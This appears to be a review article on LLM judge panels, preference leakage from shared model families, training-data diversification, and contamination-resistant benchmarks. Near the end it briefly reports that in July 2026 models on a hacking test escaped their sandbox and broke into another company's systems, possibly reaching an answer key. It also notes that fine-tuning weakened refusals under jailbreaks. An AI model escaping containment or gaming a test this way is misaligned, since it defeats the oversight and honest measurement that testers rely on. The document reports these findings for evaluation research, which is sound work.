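All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. If their errors were independent, this would be expected on fewer than one question. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, so full agreement is weaker evidence of a correct verdict than it appears.

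On two similar collections, SNLI and AlphaNLI, the panel did worse than its best member, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli also tested the judges on RewardBench, where they had to pick the better of two answers, as they would for a leaderboard. There the nine judges were worth 1.99 independent votes, and the panel was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for its best member. Asking the judges to reason step by step on the MNLI questions made their errors more alike. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, except for one unstable method that did better on one test but worse than a simple majority on another.

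### A panel that beat all its members

Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, got a more encouraging result at Amazon. Their judges read product descriptions and decided whether a stated detail, such as "colour: silver", was correct, incorrect or impossible to determine. Seven models, each from a different family, used three differently worded prompts each, making 21 judges. They checked 12,726 products in four languages.

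The panel of 21 judges was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for its best member. But by Kohli's formula, the panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, barely more than Kohli's panel of nine.

A majority vote corrects a mistake only when most of the judges are right. The product judges were right 88.0% of the time on average, so a judge that made a mistake was usually outvoted. On MNLI, Kohli's judges averaged only 67.5% accuracy, and wrong majorities were common. This can be only part of the explanation, because Kohli's panel also lost to its best member on RewardBench, where accuracy was high.

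The two studies also determined the correct answers differently. Kohli used answers from people who had never seen the panel's verdicts. Scarinci and colleagues started with labels from the program that generated the product descriptions. They accepted a label without human review if the panel's majority agreed with it, as it did in 88.9% of cases. An expert who checked 400 of these cases disagreed with the label in 12. Each mistaken label counts as a success for the panel and a failure for any judge that rightly dissented. Correcting them all would lower the panel's score by about two points, so its lead over the best judge is probably smaller than it appears.

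Both panels beat their average member, by 4.5 points on MNLI and 7.2 points on the product descriptions. A team can't tell which of its judges is best without human grades, so the average member may be a fairer comparison than the best one. Teams that have human grades should check whether one good judge would be enough.

The studies seem to disagree about the value of using several families because they measured different things. In *SynthAVE*, judges from the same family were one model with different prompts. Their errors correlated at 0.53, compared with 0.34 across families. In Kohli's panel, judges from the same family were different models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Their errors correlated at about 0.44, compared with 0.39 across families, and the most similar pair, at 0.60, was Claude and Gemini, which come from different families. Rewording a prompt evidently adds little independence.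 Using a second model adds more, but whether it comes from another company matters less than one might expect.

With three judges, the product panel averaged 91.8% accuracy using three families with one prompt each, and 89.9% using one family with three prompts. But drawing judges from different families has limits. In Kohli's panel, keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number of votes from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard questions.

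### Choosing the members

The problem persists with newer models. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 judges from ten providers, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on the same three collections of sentences that Kohli used. Together, the 32 judges were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes.

Li, Yu and Li then looked for better panels of five or seven judges. They started with the most accurate individual judges and tried every way of replacing one or two of them. In every case, they found a panel that made more varied errors and was 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate. The judges they removed ranked between 1st and 6th for individual accuracy, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. A strong judge adds little if another member already makes the same mistakes. However, they chose and tested the panels on the same questions, so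 the gains might be smaller on new ones. The search also requires human labels.

On leaderboards, the choice of panel members can decide which model wins. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni and colleagues used a reference panel with one judge from each of the four model families in their study. Switching to a panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the two candidates changed 18.5% of the pairwise results. Removing one family from the reference panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of them, depending on the family.

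These figures show how much the results depend on the panel, but not how many results were wrong. The balanced panel is not neutral either, because it includes a relative of each candidate. These relatives favour opposing candidates, but their preferences cancel completely only if they are equally strong, and Gemma's was more than twice as strong as Llama's.

### Judges that make the same mistakes as a candidate

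A judge can also favour a candidate from a different family if the two happen to think alike. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this with nine judges and 39 candidates. They measured how similar two models were by how often they chose the same option on multiple-choice questions:

similarity = ( observed agreement − expected agreement ) / ( 1 − expected agreement )

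The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would choose the same option. If two models agreed 70% of the time and their expected agreement was 50%, their similarity would be 0.4. The measure counts two wrong answers as agreement only if they are the same wrong answer.

The candidates also answered the 8,707 questions in their own words, and the judges marked these answers right or wrong without seeing the correct ones. Judges passed more answers from candidates that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation reflects ability, since good candidates resemble good judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the candidates' accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for all nine judges.

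Shared errors can explain this result without favouritism. If a judge and a candidate would both name Sydney as the capital of Australia, the judge will mark the candidate's wrong answer correct, whatever its style. The candidate's score will still be too high, and a rule based on vendors or families won't catch the error. Adding judges won't help either if they make the same mistake.

Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, which would make independent judges harder to find. The two studies of sentence pairs fit this trend. Calculated from the effective number of votes, the average correlations between the 32 newer judges' errors were 0.49, 0.43 and 0.48 on MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI, compared with 0.39, 0.35 and 0.33 for Kohli's nine older judges. The newer panel included more models from the same companies, but only 42 of its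 496 pairs of judges shared a company, so this can explain only part of the rise.

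## Diversifying the training data

If independent judges are getting harder to find, developers can instead change what the models learn from. Li, Sun and colleagues expressed hope for more diverse training data, which could mean two things. A developer could train the student on text from many writers so that it doesn't copy any one generator's style, or a tester could train the judge on such text so that it stops preferring one style. Both approaches can use either text written by people or multi-source data, which is synthetic training text written by several models.

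Only the student's developer can apply the first remedy. Testers can apply the second, but they can retrain a judge only if its developer allows it, which usually limits them to open-weight models.

### Diluting the generator's style

Li and colleagues' experiment with mixed training data comes closest to testing the first remedy. They trained Mistral models on sets of 30,000 examples, of which GPT-4o or Gemini wrote 3,000, 9,000, 15,000 or 21,000. In one version, the rest came from three collections that Li and colleagues describe as human-written. In the other, the rest were the answers supplied with the UltraFeedback prompts. Various models, including WizardLM and Falcon, had written those answers.

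The preference leakage score rose with the share of the student's training data that came from the generator, and there was no clear threshold below which the bias disappeared. The researchers call the relationship directly proportional. If that is exactly right, a student that gets 10% of its data from the generator should show a tenth of the full effect, or 2.9% instead of 28.7% on Arena-Hard and 1.8% instead of 18.4% on AlpacaEval.

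Scores that low are hard to distinguish from zero. When Li and colleagues reworded the judges' instructions, the score for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and LLaMA moved from −1.5% to 4.5% on Arena-Hard and from 1.4% to −1.2% on AlpacaEval. The experiment is good evidence that diluting judge-related training data reduces the bias, but it can't show whether a small amount of that data is harmless.

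It also leaves open whether the share or the amount of the generator's answers matters, because the total was fixed at 30,000 and a smaller share always meant fewer of them. The dental trial varied only the amount, and more data didn't consistently widen the gap between the two judges. Together, these results weakly suggest that the share matters more. If so, adding other writers' text would work better than using less of the generator's.

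### People or other models?

Li and colleagues plot the results for the two kinds of filler separately but don't discuss which one reduced the bias more. Any difference would be hard to interpret, because the human-written examples came with their own prompts, so the writer wasn't the only difference between the two kinds.

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) make a cleaner comparison in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*. They took Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 questions with human-written answers, and set aside a tenth of it for testing. They then fine-tuned the assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of answers to the remaining 13,500 questions. Llama wrote all the answers in the first set. In the second, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Falcon models of similar size each wrote a quarter. The third set kept the human answers.

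Schaffelder and Gatt used perplexity to measure how well the original Llama could predict what each trained model wrote. Perplexity falls to 1 when a text is perfectly predictable. The last column shows each figure as the rough probability that Llama gave to each token.

| Who wrote the training answers | Perplexity of the trained model's text | Probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no fine-tuning) | 1.30 | 77% |
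| Llama alone | 1.26 | 79% |
| Four models | 1.38 | 72% |
| People | 2.68 | 37% |

Training on four models' answers moved the student's writing away from Llama's, but much less than training on human answers did, partly because language models write more like each other than like people. The original Llama's median perplexity was 1.32 on its own answers to the training questions, 2.60 on the other three models' answers and 7.04 on the human ones.

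The comparison probably understates what a mixture can do, because the student was already a Llama assistant and a quarter of the mixture was Llama's own text. A student built from another company's pretrained model, as in the preference leakage experiments, might change more. Still, a developer who wants to avoid a generator's style would probably do better to buy some human writing than to add a fourth or fifth model.

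### Smaller bias, but from more judges

Mixing generators gives more judges a conflict of interest, because a student model trained on data from three families is related to the judges from all three.

Suppose Wren's team divides its 30,000 prompts equally among Heron, Kestrel and Plover, three unrelated families. Suppose also that the bias is proportional to each family's share and that all three families favour their students equally strongly. The table shows how many points each judge adds to Wren's win rate.

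| Judge | Wren trained on Heron alone | Wren trained on all three |
|---|---|---|
| Heron | +6 | +2 |
| Kestrel | 0 | +2 |
| Plover | 0 | +2 |
| Average | +2 | +2 |

The worst-case bias falls from six points to two, which helps anyone who has to accept whatever judge a leaderboard uses. But all three judges are now biased, and a panel of them would still add two points to Wren's score.

A team that chooses its own judge can do better by keeping one model family out of the training data and using that family as the judge. For example, it could buy text from Heron and Kestrel and grade with Plover. This is the separate-judge defence arranged in advance, and it works only if Plover has no tie to the other two.

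Varied data would help a public ranking more if every candidate used the same mixture. Each candidate would then get about the same bonus from each judge, so the bonuses would cancel out in comparisons. Any candidate trained mainly on human text instead would still be at a disadvantage.

### Several sources with one ancestor

A dataset that mixes answers from several models can be less varied than it looks. Alpaca and Vicuna come from different teams, but both were trained on the output of GPT models, so if a dataset took half its answers from each, its style would still come mainly from GPT models.

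In the inheritance experiments, student models taught at second hand showed 82% to 94% as much preference leakage as those taught directly.

Suppose Wren's team buys equal amounts of text from four models: Heron 2, two models that learned from it, and one unrelated model. Heron 2 itself wrote 25% of the data. If its two descendants pass on its style as well as the Mistral students did, its effective share is between 66% and 72%. This estimate may be too high for descendants built from other pretrained models, because the old and new students in the experiments both started as Mistral-7B. But the team should evidently group models by ancestor rather than by name, which is hard when developers hide what their models learned from.

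A team could easily delete Heron's opening summaries and closing cautions before training on its text, but a filter that looks for specific phrases would probably miss much of the generator's influence. In the inheritance results, GPT-4o's and Gemini's influence survived even when a different model wrote every sentence in answer to new prompts, so it was not tied to particular sentences or topics. Li and colleagues didn't test this kind of filtering.

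Filtering can even introduce a bias. Suppose ten unrelated models write the answers, and the team uses Heron to pick the best one for each prompt. The final dataset then reflects Heron's choices, although Heron wrote none of the answers. The nearest evidence is the low score in the DPO experiment, where GPT-4o and Gemini supplied only verdicts. Choosing answers seems to pass on much less bias than writing them, though perhaps still some.

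### Training the judge on more writers

Schaffelder and Gatt's main evidence on favouritism concerns diversifying the training data. They used their fine-tuned Llama models as judges to test whether the models still preferred Llama's writing.

Four models of similar size and a person had each summarised the same 100 news articles. Each judge compared all ten pairs of summaries for each article in both orders, making 2,000 comparisons. A summary's score in a comparison is the probability the judge gave to choosing it, divided by the total probability it gave to the two choices. The next table shows each writer's average score from the 8B judge.

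| What the judge was fine-tuned on | Llama | Qwen | Gemma | Falcon | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Llama's answers | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Four models' answers | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Human answers | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Schaffelder and Gatt measure self-preference by subtracting the average score of the three other models from Llama's score. The difference was 0.258 before fine-tuning, 0.193 after training on Llama's answers, 0.159 after training on multi-source data and −0.013 after training on human data.

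Like the naive measure from the study of four model families, this one counts any real superiority of Llama's summaries as bias, so the score of 0.258 is weak evidence of bias on its own. But the summaries stayed the same throughout, so any fall in the score must come from a change in the judge.

However, this change may not reflect greater fairness. After training on human answers, the 8B judge gave all five writers scores between 0.49 and 0.51. Schaffelder and Gatt describe this as eliminating the bias, but a judge that flipped a coin or always chose the first summary would produce the same scores. Fine-tuning on human answers also seems to have damaged the model more generally. In a separate test of how it answered harmful requests, the average quality of its answers fell from 4.95 to 2.79 out of 5.

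The smaller improvements from synthetic data have a similar weakness. After multi-source training, the judge's self-preference fell by 38%, but its preference for model-written summaries over human ones also fell, by 45%. The judge seems to have become less decisive about everything, and nothing suggests that the training specifically reduced its preference for Llama.

### The larger judge

The results for Llama-3.1-70B are more convincing. Schaffelder and Gatt trained it on answers from small, medium and large models. The small models were the same as before. The medium ones were Llama 70B, Qwen 72B, Mistral Large and Cohere's Command R+, and the large ones were Llama 405B, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

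| What the 70B judge was fine-tuned on | Self-preference | Preference for models over people | Dangerous answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.238 | 0.620 | 14.1% |
| Llama 8B | 0.122 | 0.598 | 64.1% |
| Four small models | 0.115 | 0.488 | 39.6% |
| Llama 70B | 0.179 | 0.613 | 21.9% |
| Four medium models | 0.126 | 0.608 | 28.8% |
| Llama 405B | 0.149 | 0.613 | 30.1% |
| Four large models | 0.122 | 0.613 | 50.8% |
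| Human answers | 0.060 | 0.498 | 48.4% |

(The last column belongs to the safety tests described below.)

With medium and large sources, self-preference fell by up to half, while the preference for model-written text barely changed. After training on human answers, the judge still separated the summaries clearly, with scores from 0.10 for people to 0.68 for Qwen, so indecision alone doesn't explain the drop. It also no longer ranked Llama first.

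But most of the improvement didn't depend on variety. Averaged over the three sizes, training on Llama's answers alone lowered self-preference from 0.238 to 0.150, and using four sources lowered it to 0.121. The extra reduction ranged from 0.007 with small sources to 0.053 with medium ones. Schaffelder and Gatt call it marginal, and they give no margins of error for these scores.

Surprisingly, training a judge on Llama's text makes it favour Llama's text less. This may be because the original Llama wrote the summaries, and any fine-tuning makes the judge a slightly different model from the one that wrote them.

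The result also fits poorly with the theory that judges favour text they can easily predict. After training on Llama's answers, human text became harder for the 8B model to predict, with average perplexity on human answers rising from 8.33 to 11.04. If the theory were right, the model's bias against human summaries should have grown, but it shrank from 0.558 to 0.368. Multi-source training made human text easier to predict, with a perplexity of 6.88, and the bias fell further, to 0.309.

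Retraining did far less to reduce the judge's preference for model-written summaries over human ones. The original 70B judge almost never chose a human summary, and after training on human answers it still gave human summaries an average score of only 0.10. The human summaries may have deserved some of these low scores, since nobody checked which summaries were better. If they didn't, a student trained on people's writing would still lose to students of language models, even if the judge treated all language models equally.

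The format of the verdict mattered more than the training data. When the judges scored each summary from 1 to 5 instead of comparing pairs, self-preference almost vanished. Before any fine-tuning, the 8B judge gave Llama's summaries 0.115 points more than the other models', and the 70B judge gave them 0.020 points more. The 70B judge even scored Qwen's summaries higher than its own, though it still scored human summaries 1.06 points lower than the models'. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that a forced choice brings out small differences in style that hardly affect a score.

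### Was it the variety?

Schaffelder and Gatt warn that their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of diversity. Their source models differ in family, style and safety training as well as in number, and any of these could have affected the judge.

Moving from one source to four also cut Llama's share of the training data from 100% to 25%, so the benefit may have come from training on less Llama text rather than on more varied text. Training the Llama judge on Qwen's answers alone would help distinguish the two explanations. If that judge showed as little self-preference as the multi-source one, variety would be unnecessary.

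The researchers also did not test the mixture a tester would most want to use, one that excludes the judge's own family. Nor did they test judges from other families or full fine-tuning. They used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added values and leaving the model's original ones unchanged, and they note that using LoRA may have weakened the effects.

The experiment also didn't test preference leakage, because the judges compared summaries by Llama and by models from other families, not by students that had learned from those models. A judge with a weaker preference for Llama's own writing would presumably also have a weaker preference for a student's imitation of it.

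Training a judge on other models' text also makes it a relative of those models. By Li and colleagues' definition, a Llama judge fine-tuned on Qwen's answers has an inheritance link to Qwen. If it then graded a student model trained on Qwen's outputs, there would be a new risk of favouritism. The tester would at least know about this link because they created it.

### Side effects on safety

Fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the new data is harmless. Schaffelder and Gatt tested this by combining 40 harmful questions with 28 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into answering. Llama 70B graded the 1,120 answers, and the last column of the table above gives the share it rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for harmfulness.

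Every kind of fine-tuning made the 70B model less safe under these attacks. Using a variety of source models cut dangerous answers from 64.1% to 39.6% when the sources were small, but increased them when the sources were larger, from 30.1% to 50.8% with the large models. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that each large model has more detailed criteria for what to refuse, and that combining their answers may send conflicting signals.

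Training on human answers weakened refusals most when there was no jailbreak. The 8B model gave dangerous answers to 47.2% of plainly harmful questions after training on human answers, compared with 2.1% after training on multi-source data and 1.3% before any fine-tuning. Human answers were therefore the worst data for preserving refusals, although they reduced self-preference the most.

A judge that only reads test answers has few chances to help a criminal, so this matters more for the first remedy, where people will use the model trained on the mixture. The exact percentages deserve some caution, because a Llama model graded other Llama models and no person checked its ratings.

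### The developer's incentives

The student's developer controls the training data but often gains from the bias. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard publish the names of their judges, so a developer who wants a high rank can buy training text from the judge's model family. If leakage is proportional to the share of that text in the training data, each increase raises the score a little more.

Developers can introduce this bias without intending to. Li and colleagues attribute the overlap between generators and judges to teams using the most advanced models for both jobs because they want the best quality. Human writing is probably the better way to dilute a generator's style, but it is more expensive.

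A developer who diversifies may also be unable to tell whether it worked. Suppose Wren's team replaces half of Heron's answers with text from weaker models, and its win rate under a Heron judge falls from 58% to 54%. Some of the fall might be because the judge favours the student less, and some might be because the student's answers are worse. Li and colleagues report only preference leakage scores for their mixtures, so their experiment doesn't show how mixing affected the quality of the students' answers. From the team's point of view, it has paid more and dropped on the leaderboard, while rivals who stayed with Heron have moved up.

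The leaderboard's operator can reduce this incentive by picking the judge at random after the developers have submitted their models. If the choice were between Heron, Kestrel and Plover, then under the same assumptions as before, Wren's expected bonus would be two points whether its team had bought all its data from Heron or a third from each family. The team could therefore choose its data for quality. It would still have an incentive to prefer text written by models to text written by people, because all three judges might favour it.

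## Contamination-resistant tests and what they protect against

A leaderboard's operator chooses both the questions and the judge. Most contamination-resistant benchmarks guard against overlap between training data and test items, but not against a link between the judge and the model that generated the training data. A test can therefore be free of data contamination but still exposed to preference leakage, or the reverse.

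### Two opposite cases

Suppose a tester writes 200 essay questions, collects Wren's essays the same day and has Heron 2 Pro grade them. Wren can't have memorised questions written that day, so there is no data contamination. But Wren still writes in Heron 2's style, and the judge favours that style as much as it would on an old test.

Now suppose the tester uses a mathematics test that has been on the web for years, and a program compares each final number with an answer key. Preference leakage can't affect the scores, because the program doesn't judge the prose. But Wren may have seen the questions and answers during training.

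Training on test questions can seriously inflate a model's scores. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two versions of Qwen2.5-7B. One was trained on 15,000 clean examples and the other on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of each of six complete tests. The clean version averaged 42.5% on those tests, while the contaminated version averaged 53.3%. It also beat a version trained on 1.2 million clean examples on two of the six tests.

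Contamination may distort models' scores more than their rankings. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) notes that results on old, possibly contaminated tests often correlate well with results on fresh ones. That could happen if most models had been trained on the same web pages and gained about equally. Preference leakage helps only models trained by the judge's relatives, so it is more likely to change the ranking.

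### When the generator has memorised the test

Wren's team could search its 30,000 training examples, find no test questions and still have a contaminated model. If Heron 2 had memorised the test, some of that knowledge might reach Wren through Heron 2's answers.

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tested this route in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. They trained a generator, Qwen3-1.7B, on GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options each, including the questions they later used for testing. The generator's score on those questions rose from 24.2% to 56.6%. They then had it answer unrelated questions from Dolly, the collection Schaffelder and Gatt used, and trained a smaller student, Qwen3-0.6B, on the answers.

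The student's GPQA score rose from 26.3% to 31.3%, while a student of a clean generator stayed at 26.3%. The difference is ten questions out of 198, on a test where guessing scores 25%, so this comparison alone is weak evidence. But all four students in the experiment improved, by an average of 4.8 points.

The researchers also trained students on only number sequences written by the contaminated generator. Qwen3-0.6B gained 3.5 points from these sequences and 2.0 points from a clean generator's, a difference of only three questions.

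A rise like this doesn't always mean contamination. Mansurov and colleagues trained the generator on the practice questions for ARC-Challenge, a school science test, but not on the test questions. Qwen3-0.6B's score on the test still rose from 50.0% to 57.3%. Its generator had become better at this kind of question and passed on some of that skill.

The generator and its students always came from the same family, and earlier research found that traits pass through number sequences only between models with a common base. Wren comes from a different pretrained model, so the most hidden version of this route might not affect it. A more ordinary version could, because a generator can write a reworded test question, or part of its solution, directly into the training data. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) warns that such text can remain after developers have deleted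 every original question.

In this mixed case, Heron 2's text causes both problems at once. Suppose Heron 2 had memorised an older set of questions and passed some of the answers on to Wren. The tester could separate the two effects by using two sets of questions and two judges:

| Judge | Wren's win rate on old questions | Wren's win rate on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Heron 2 Pro | 62% | 58% |
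| Unrelated judge | 56% | 52% |

Changing the questions removes the effect of contamination, which lowers the win rate by four points under either judge. The win rate falls by six points on either set of questions when the judge is changed, which removes the effect of preference leakage. A tester who changed only the questions would therefore remove less than half of the inflation. The comparison works only if the two sets of questions are equally hard and the two judges are equally able.

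### Regularly replaced questions

Testers can guard against contamination by asking about material that appeared after the model's training data ended. They collect recent material, such as last month's competition problems, turn it into questions, test the models, and retire the questions before newer models can be trained on them.

LiveCodeBench, a programming test, records the contest date of every problem. As systems-analysis.ru explains, a tester can then count only problems published after a model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. To compare two models on the same problems, the tester has to use the later cutoff, which leaves fewer problems.

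Test designers have extended the idea to other subjects. LiveMathematicianBench turns new mathematics research papers into multiple-choice questions every month. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) generates questions from recent news articles to test how well models search the web.

A tester can check whether a model has memorised a multiple-choice question by hiding one of the wrong options and asking the model to supply it. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 supplied the hidden option much less often on newly generated questions than on established public tests.

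Using new questions isn't enough to prevent contamination, though, because their answers can predate the model's training cutoff. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) gives the example of a question that asks a model to predict, from historical evidence, which gene causes a disease. If scientists found the gene before the cutoff, the model can recall the answer instead of predicting it.

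### LiveBench

*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) combines new questions with answers that can be scored without a judge. The paper describes 1,000 questions in 18 tasks, covering mathematics, programming, reasoning, language, data analysis and following instructions.

In several tasks, a program damages a recent text and the model has to repair it, so the original text is the answer key. In one task, the program adds common misspellings to the summary of a new scientific paper, and the model has to correct them without changing anything else. In another, the program shuffles the sentences of a new film's plot. The model gives its final answer in a fixed format, and a program extracts it and scores it from 0 to 1.

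The designers planned to replace about a sixth of the questions each month, starting with the oldest and easiest tasks, so the whole test would turn over in about six months. They publish new questions a month late, which keeps about a sixth of the current test private. To limit the cost, they planned to keep at most 50 models on the leaderboard and run them on 200 questions a month.

After each of the first two updates, the ranking of models was almost identical to the one before, with a correlation above 0.997. The updates didn't disrupt the leaderboard, but this stability is weak evidence about contamination, because the first update added only 90 questions and the second replaced 132.

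LiveBench was still in use in 2026. *Position* (2026), which examines claims that a model is the best available, gathered LiveBench results for 58 models on 21 datasets in seven categories, up from six at the start. The LiveBench paper's title now calls the test "contamination-limited", although the *LiveBench* page in Inspect Evals, a public library of test code, calls it "contamination-free". "Contamination-limited" is the better term because some of the mathematics questions came from competitions held up to 11 months earlier, and the designers relied on changing the wording and the order of the options to disguise them.

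LiveBench can't have preference leakage, because it scores answers against an answer key instead of using a model as a judge. This would be true even if the questions were old, because using new questions protects only against contamination.

White and colleagues also compared LiveBench with Arena-Hard, where GPT-4 Turbo is the judge. The two tests ranked models similarly, with a correlation of 0.88, but two GPT-4 models did noticeably better on Arena-Hard than on LiveBench. The researchers attribute this to the judge's bias towards its own family. That is plausible, but the tests measure different abilities, so the GPT-4 models may have been better at Arena-Hard's open-ended questions.

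Scores produced without a judge still depend on the scoring software. GPT-4o-mini scored 17.9% in mathematics when Inspect Evals ran it on the August 2024 questions, but 39.3% in LiveBench's own records. The maintainers of Inspect Evals found no obvious fault and pointed out that the category has only 232 questions. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a 21-point gap on that many questions, so the two programs probably differ in how they ask the questions or read the answers. Such differences can distort a score, but they don't favour the judge's relatives.

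### Private test sets

A tester can also keep questions secret instead of replacing them. Developers submit a model to the tester's server, which runs the test and returns only the score. *FictionalQA* (2025) lists this arrangement and regularly updated tests among the main responses to contamination.

FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems written by expert mathematicians, also relies on secrecy. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that such problems may still enter training data over time, because the set doesn't change. The same survey lists weaker protections for tests that must be public. Testers can publish the questions without the answers, encrypt the files, or add a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that works only if developers choose to search for it and filter out the files containing it.

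Keeping test questions secret does not keep their source material out of a model's training data. Angulo and colleagues describe a private medical test built from published case reports. Nobody has leaked a question, but a model trained on the reports can recall the diagnoses.

A model can also find the answers during the test if it can search the web or open files. In July 2026, models taking a test of hacking skills escaped their closed environment and broke into another company's systems. Accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key there, but Angulo and colleagues conclude that isolation can fail to contain a capable model. Testers therefore need to review what the model did in each run, whatever questions they use.

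If a related judge marks a private test, secrecy can make preference leakage harder to discover, because only the operator can collect the answers again and have an unrelated judge grade them. Anyone can run this check on a public test.

### Rewritten questions

New questions are expensive. The original 448-question GPQA cost more than $120,000, and the organisers of a later test, Humanity's Last Exam, set aside $500,000. Rewriting an old test costs far less, and designers hope that a model that has memorised the original wording will still have to solve the new version.

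Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested 20 ways of rewriting questions. They began with ten models that had passed three checks for contamination on all five tests in the study, then deliberately contaminated copies of them. Mild contamination meant training once on the test mixed with 20,000 other examples, and heavy contamination meant training three times on the test alone.

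Each strategy for rewriting test questions was judged by two measures. Fidelity is the share of questions on which a clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after rewriting. Resistance is the share of rewritten questions on which the clean model and its contaminated copy get the same result.

Suppose a test has five questions, and 1 means a right answer:

| Model and questions | Results |
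|---|---|
| Clean model, original questions | 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Clean model, rewritten questions | 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Contaminated model, rewritten questions | 1, 1, 1, 0, 1 |

The first two rows agree on four questions out of five, so fidelity is 0.8. The last two agree on three, so resistance is 0.6. A strategy needs high scores on both, because leaving the test unchanged gives perfect fidelity and replacing the mathematics questions with history questions could give excellent resistance, but neither would solve the problem.

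These are some of the results for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, averaged over the ten models:

| Change to the questions | Fidelity | Resistance, mild contamination | Resistance, heavy contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.880 | 0.855 |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 0.872 | 0.886 | 0.865 |
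| Six changes combined | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| New question in a similar style | 0.696 | 0.912 | 0.893 |
| New question on related basic facts | 0.655 | 0.971 | 0.965 |

Light rewording barely helped. Even six changes combined reduced the share of results altered by mild contamination only from 11.8% to 9.9%. New questions on related facts reduced it to 2.9%, but their fidelity was low, with results matching those on the original questions only 65.5% of the time. That isn't far above chance, since a model that was right 65% of the time on two unrelated sets of questions would have matching results on 0.65² + 0.35², or 54.5%, of the pairs.

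Sun and colleagues conclude that no strategy achieved both fidelity and resistance, and that none improved resistance on all five tests. The strategies that wrote new questions improved it on both tests where the researchers tried them. Translation into Chinese also worked well on RepliQA, a set of questions about invented people and places. Under mild contamination, the translated questions had a fidelity of 0.962 and a resistance of 0.966, while the unchanged questions had a resistance of 0.709. But translation didn't improve resistance on MMLU, so a tester can't assume that a strategy that works on one test will work on another.

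Some rewrites changed the meaning of the questions. One strategy turned "At what age can you vote?" into a question about the United States, which made the original answer wrong. Another replaced a request for the products of a chemical reaction with a request to compare that reaction with others of the same type.

A strategy can have low fidelity even when its rewrites are good, because some models are sensitive to wording. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models often fail a question and then succeed on a paraphrase, as well as the reverse. Memorising the original question can't explain why a model succeeds only on the paraphrase. If a model is sensitive to wording, a drop in its score after rewording may be mistaken for evidence of contamination.

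Later work gives more reason to doubt rewording as a defence. In *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained models on paraphrases of 660 questions from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, keeping the numbers and answers the same, and then tested the models on the original wording. They estimated each model's chance of solving each question from 50 attempts and compared it with a clean model's chance. For Llama-2, the average gap was 0.33 after training on the originals and 0.25 after training on paraphrases, with each difficulty level weighted equally. Rewording evidently removed only a small part of the effect.

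Hou and colleagues also showed why averages can mislead. One existing method is designed to suppress memorised answers while the model generates text. It brought Llama-2's average score to within 2.4 points of the clean model's, compared with 31.9 points without it. But it made some questions too hard for the model and left others too easy, and these errors cancelled out in the average. The gap measured question by question fell only from 0.33 to 0.29.

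### Questions generated by a program

A program can produce new questions without any source text. For a logic puzzle, it can pick a solution at random and then add clues that match it until no other solution is possible. In one LiveBench puzzle, three people stand in a line, each with a different food, nationality and hobby. The person who likes garlic is on the far left. The Chinese person stands between the one who likes cucumber and the one who likes puzzles, and the Thai person is somewhere to the right of the one who does magic tricks. Only one arrangement fits these clues, and in it the Thai person's hobby is filmmaking.

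A program can build each question from a known solution, so a tester can generate a fresh set of questions and answers for every test. It can also vary an existing mathematics problem by changing the names and numbers and recalculating the answer.

Contamination-resistant tests prevent a model from memorising particular answers, but not from practising the same type of question. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo 3, a model with public training data, on half of the questions in ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles. Accuracy rose by 11.5 points on that half and by 6.5 points on the half it hadn't seen. With MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form, it rose by about 20 points on both halves.

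These gains mostly didn't extend to other tests of similar abilities. The researchers conclude that the models had learned to do well on one particular test rather than to reason better. The comparison for MuSR is weak, though, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the other test, where an improvement in reasoning might not have shown up.

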